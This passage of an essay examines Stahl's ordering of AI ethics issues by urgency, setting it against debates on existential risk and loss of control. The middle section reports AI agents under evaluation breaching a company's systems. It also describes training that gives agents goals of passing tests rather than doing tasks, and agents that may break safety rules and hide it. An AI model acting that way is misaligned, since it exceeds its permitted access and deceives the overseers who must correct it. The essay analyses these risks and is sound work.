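At the end of his chapter, Stahl suggests that one could also order the issues by how near they are. Machine-learning issues are the most immediate, digital-world issues come in between, and metaphysical issues are "long-term, if not perpetual, questions". "Long-term" and "perpetual" fit different parts of the metaphysical category. Whether a machine can be conscious is a perpetual question, since philosophers may argue about it forever. The singularity is a long-term concern because, if it happens, it will happen at a particular time.

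The middle position of the digital-world issues is also odd, because predictive policing and the energy use of data centres are already affecting people. Stahl presumably means that the full effects of such systems on society take longer to appear.

### Presentists and futurists

Stahl refers here to Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Baum's 2018 paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divides AI experts into two factions. "Presentists" want to focus on existing and near-term AI, while "futurists" want to focus on AI that could radically transform the world in the long term. Baum notes that some experts hold both views.

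Some futurists mainly want to build a machine with general intelligence. Others argue from ethics that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and these could far outnumber the people alive today. On this view, anything that could change the course of civilisation matters a great deal, even if it is unlikely and centuries away. Baum concedes that this can seem harsh. Racial bias in criminal sentencing would get little attention if it had little effect on the distant future, even though people object to it on the same principle of equality.

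Baum says that presentists prefer to work on existing systems and to avoid speculation. Some also worry about their reputation. Baum cites the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that his colleagues avoided work on advanced AI for fear of "losing our respectability".

Baum wanted to reconcile the factions, so he proposed measures that would help with both near-term and long-term AI, such as research on making any AI more beneficial and social norms that encourage researchers to care about the effects of their work. Stahl instead uses the distinction to sort the issues themselves by "temporal proximity and urgency". Baum's futurists would not accept that nearer issues are more urgent.

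### Where existential risk fits

Existential risk has no category of its own and is not among SHERPA's 39 issues. Stahl mentions it only as one possible outcome of the singularity, and he finds this kind of speculation "not particularly enlightening".

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Its examples are human extinction, advanced AI that permanently disempowers humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Such a regime might need only better surveillance and policing, not superintelligence. In Stahl's scheme, it would be an extreme case of the digital-world issues of democracy and power, so existential risk does not fit entirely within the metaphysical category.

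Stahl's case for treating the metaphysical issues as less urgent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. These issues mostly depend on general AI.
2. General AI does not exist, and Stahl expects none that most experts would accept as such "during the coming decades".
3. Organisations do not work on these issues, and most policy documents ignore them.
4. So these issues are "not particularly urgent".

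The argument also needs an unstated premise, that a problem decades away is not urgent now.

### Loss of control without general AI

The first premise fails for loss of control. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, defines this as any case in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The system need not be conscious or match humans in every domain. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, names three conditions that could together cause it: the system has a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), it is able to act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so.

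Ordinary machine learning can produce a misaligned goal. During training, developers reward a system for certain results, and it may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied them, such as passing a test rather than doing the task well. Developers cannot directly inspect what the system has learned because it is opaque. It is also unpredictable, so it may behave differently in use even after passing their tests.

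Stahl defines machine-learning issues partly by opacity and unpredictability, so by his own criterion loss of control should be one of the most immediate concerns. How much access an operator gives the system is closer to a digital-world issue, and a takeover by a superintelligence would be a metaphysical one. These are parts or degrees of the same problem, but Stahl ranks them separately, from first to last.

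In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bengio said that all three conditions were present together in a real system. The panel's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that agents may then knowingly break safety rules and hide it.

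The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will remain controllable. A single breach that people stopped is weak evidence about extinction risk, but much better evidence that control can fail in smaller ways before experts agree that general AI exists.

### Stahl's forecast

Stahl based his forecast on the "exceedingly slow" progress towards general AI. In the book he points out that symbolic AI had not achieved its aims in 65 years. Because he used "good old-fashioned AI" as another name for general AI, he treated the failure of one method as evidence about the goal. But he also accepted that machine learning might lead to general AI, and symbolic AI's record is weak evidence of how quickly machine learning would advance.

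The claim about slow progress is less plausible now than when it was made. A single model can now hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems without separate training for each task, so it does not fit Stahl's description of narrow AI. Whether such a model counts as general AI is still disputed. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that generally intelligent systems already exist by reasonable standards. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that their claim derives from functionalism, which explains the mind by what it does rather than what it is made of.

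Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. This gives Stahl some support, but the question concerned one route to general AI, not when it would arrive, and the survey predates the agents of 2026.

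Taken literally, Stahl's forecast could still come true, because most experts may not agree for decades that any system is general AI. He doubted that people would recognise it if it appeared. But this makes the forecast a poor guide to urgency, because an agent that breaks into a company's systems does the same damage whatever experts call it.

### Attention from organisations and governments

The third premise was a reasonable description of the organisations that Stahl's team studied, but it reflects how much attention they gave to an issue rather than how important the issue is. Stahl says that most policy documents ignore metaphysical issues because their writers implicitly assume that no policy is needed. If so, the omission cannot be evidence that no policy is needed.

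Governments have since paid more attention to extreme risks. In 2023 many AI researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech that September. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, includes loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on extinction risk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control.

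Critics could reply that this attention proves only that a frightening story has spread. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records the claim that fear of AI doom can be used to control regulation. The reply is fair, but the same reasoning applies to the lack of attention in 2020, which may show only that the story had not yet spread. The premise may still hold for other metaphysical issues, such as machine consciousness.

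### Does later mean less urgent?

How urgent a problem is depends partly on when people need to start working on it, which is the time until the harm occurs minus the time needed to prepare. If a harm is 30 years away and takes 28 years to prepare for, work must start within two years. A harm three years away that takes six months to prepare for can wait slightly longer, two and a half years. Severity matters too, because missing the deadline is worse if the harm is irreversible.

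Baum (2016) describes experts who want action against superintelligence now, even if it is decades or centuries away, because the catastrophe could be so large. Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) discusses how the AI researcher Oren Etzioni challenged the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited a survey suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was imminent. The same reply applies to Stahl's forecast, even if the forecast is correct.

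A better argument for waiting is that early work may be useless. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot. *Why They Disagree* records a similar argument that if the danger is centuries away, current actions are unlikely to affect it, and people living closer to the time will be better placed to act.

In *The ethics of ChatGPT* (2023), Stahl and Damian Eke cite a difficulty that David Collingridge described in 1981. Short-term developments are easy to predict but hard to change, while long-term ones may be easy to steer but are hard to predict. This is a reason to start early, but also to doubt that early work will address the right problem. That doubt has weakened for loss of control, because researchers can now study failures in real agents.

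### The case for concentrating on present harms

The "distraction argument", as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls it, is that a focus on unlikely but extreme risks draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that already fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Those harms are well documented, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites more than 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did.

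The strength of the distraction argument depends on how likely the extreme risks are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if leading arguments for existential risk from AI fail, work on poverty, global health, climate change and present harms from AI may become relatively more attractive. Someone who considers a catastrophe extremely unlikely can therefore reach Stahl's ranking without assuming that distant problems never matter.

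Attard-Frost and Widder defend a similar ranking without relying on probabilities. They used the expanded version of Stahl's scheme to organise a review of 67 sources on AI value chains, the networks of people and organisations that provide resources to AI systems or receive resources from them. They call the metaphysical issues "purely speculative" and argue that the underlying concerns extend ones we can already observe. A superintelligence that accumulated resources would raise questions about how power is distributed, which already arise between people today. An artificial moral agent that distributed benefits and harms would resemble people who do so through automated systems. Attard-Frost and Widder conclude that researchers should study the existing cases and that purely speculative futures do not merit significant study.

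Attard-Frost and Widder chose the 67 sources to illustrate the concerns in the scheme, not to measure how serious or likely each one is, so the sources do not establish this conclusion. Their argument about continuity is reasonable for the distribution of power but weaker for loss of control. Courts and regulators can at least try to restrain a powerful company, whereas loss of control means by definition that people cannot reliably restrain the system. If future problems grow out of present ones, that is also a reason to ask how much worse the present ones could become.

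Research on present and future problems can overlap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers from AI ethics and AI safety. It finds that ethics concentrates on issues such as bias, fairness and labour conditions, while most work on the inner mechanisms of models belongs to safety. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* notes that transparency research in ethics and interpretability research in safety both address opacity. A method that showed why a model rejects job applicants might also help reveal a harmful goal. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise argue that it is a mistake to see these concerns as disconnected.

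### Problems with dividing issues by time

Prunkl and Whittlestone object to the division itself, arguing that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. Each is a matter of degree. Current AI can have effects that last for generations, for example if biased systems entrench inequality or if constant data collection changes what people expect of privacy. They warn that researchers may neglect such cases because these fall between near-term and long-term research.

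Applied to some of the issues in Stahl's scheme, their four dimensions give roughly the following picture.

| Issue | AI involved | When effects occur | Certainty | Possible extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in CV screening | Current | Now, with possible lasting inequality | High | Many job applicants |
| Changing norms of privacy | Current | Over years or decades | Moderate | Whole societies |
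| Loss of control | Current to far more advanced | From now on | High for small incidents, low for catastrophe | One organisation to all of humanity |
| Machine consciousness | Unknown | Unknown | Low | Possibly millions of moral patients |

The entries are rough, but they show why a single ranking by time is misleading. Loss of control would rank near the top for possible extent and near the bottom for the certainty of its worst outcomes. How to weigh these criteria is partly an ethical question. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that people may disagree about whether we owe more to those alive today than to future generations, or whether the worst-off should come first. Someone who puts the worst-off first might work on bias even while accepting that loss of control is a serious danger.

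### Stahl's later articles

Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, again sorts issues by time, but into two groups instead of three. Fairness, privacy and reliability are near-term concerns. Unemployment, effects on democracy, military use and environmental damage are now long-term concerns, as are superintelligence and machine consciousness. Stahl calls the last two "strongly contested" but thinks them worth considering because they are so visible in the media and the public imagination. He does not cite how severe their consequences could be.

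Stahl does take severity into account in his 2024 article with Eke, first published online in September 2023. They assessed ChatGPT against a list of 93 partly overlapping issues. They scored the likelihood and severity of each possible impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores, rating benefits and harms separately. Eleven issues received the maximum score of 9 for benefits, and 30 received it for harms, including responsibility, bias and safety. Stahl and Eke say that the scores express their own interpretations and that other researchers could reach different results.

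Although this method includes severity, it would still favour likely harms over unlikely catastrophes. A harm with a likelihood of 1 can score no more than 3, even if that harm is human extinction, while a likely harm of medium severity scores 6. A longer severity scale would remove this limit, but extinction could then outrank every other issue on the basis of a guessed probability.

Stahl and Eke considered only ChatGPT's immediate consequences, to avoid "general speculation". They excluded general AI and its philosophical implications, but added that these "may well turn out to be the most significant ethical implications of ChatGPT". This limit is reasonable for a study of one product, but the scores cannot be used to compare general AI with the issues Stahl and Eke assessed.

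In *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT*, Stahl (2025) cites a description of GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, as a significant step towards general AI, and says the description was based on "rigorous scientific testing". This is hard to reconcile with his statement four years earlier that progress was exceedingly slow. He still places questions about the mind and consciousness at the long-term end of the debate. A brief search found no statement on existential risk that Stahl made from 2023 to 2026, so it is unclear whether recent progress has changed how urgent he considers that risk.
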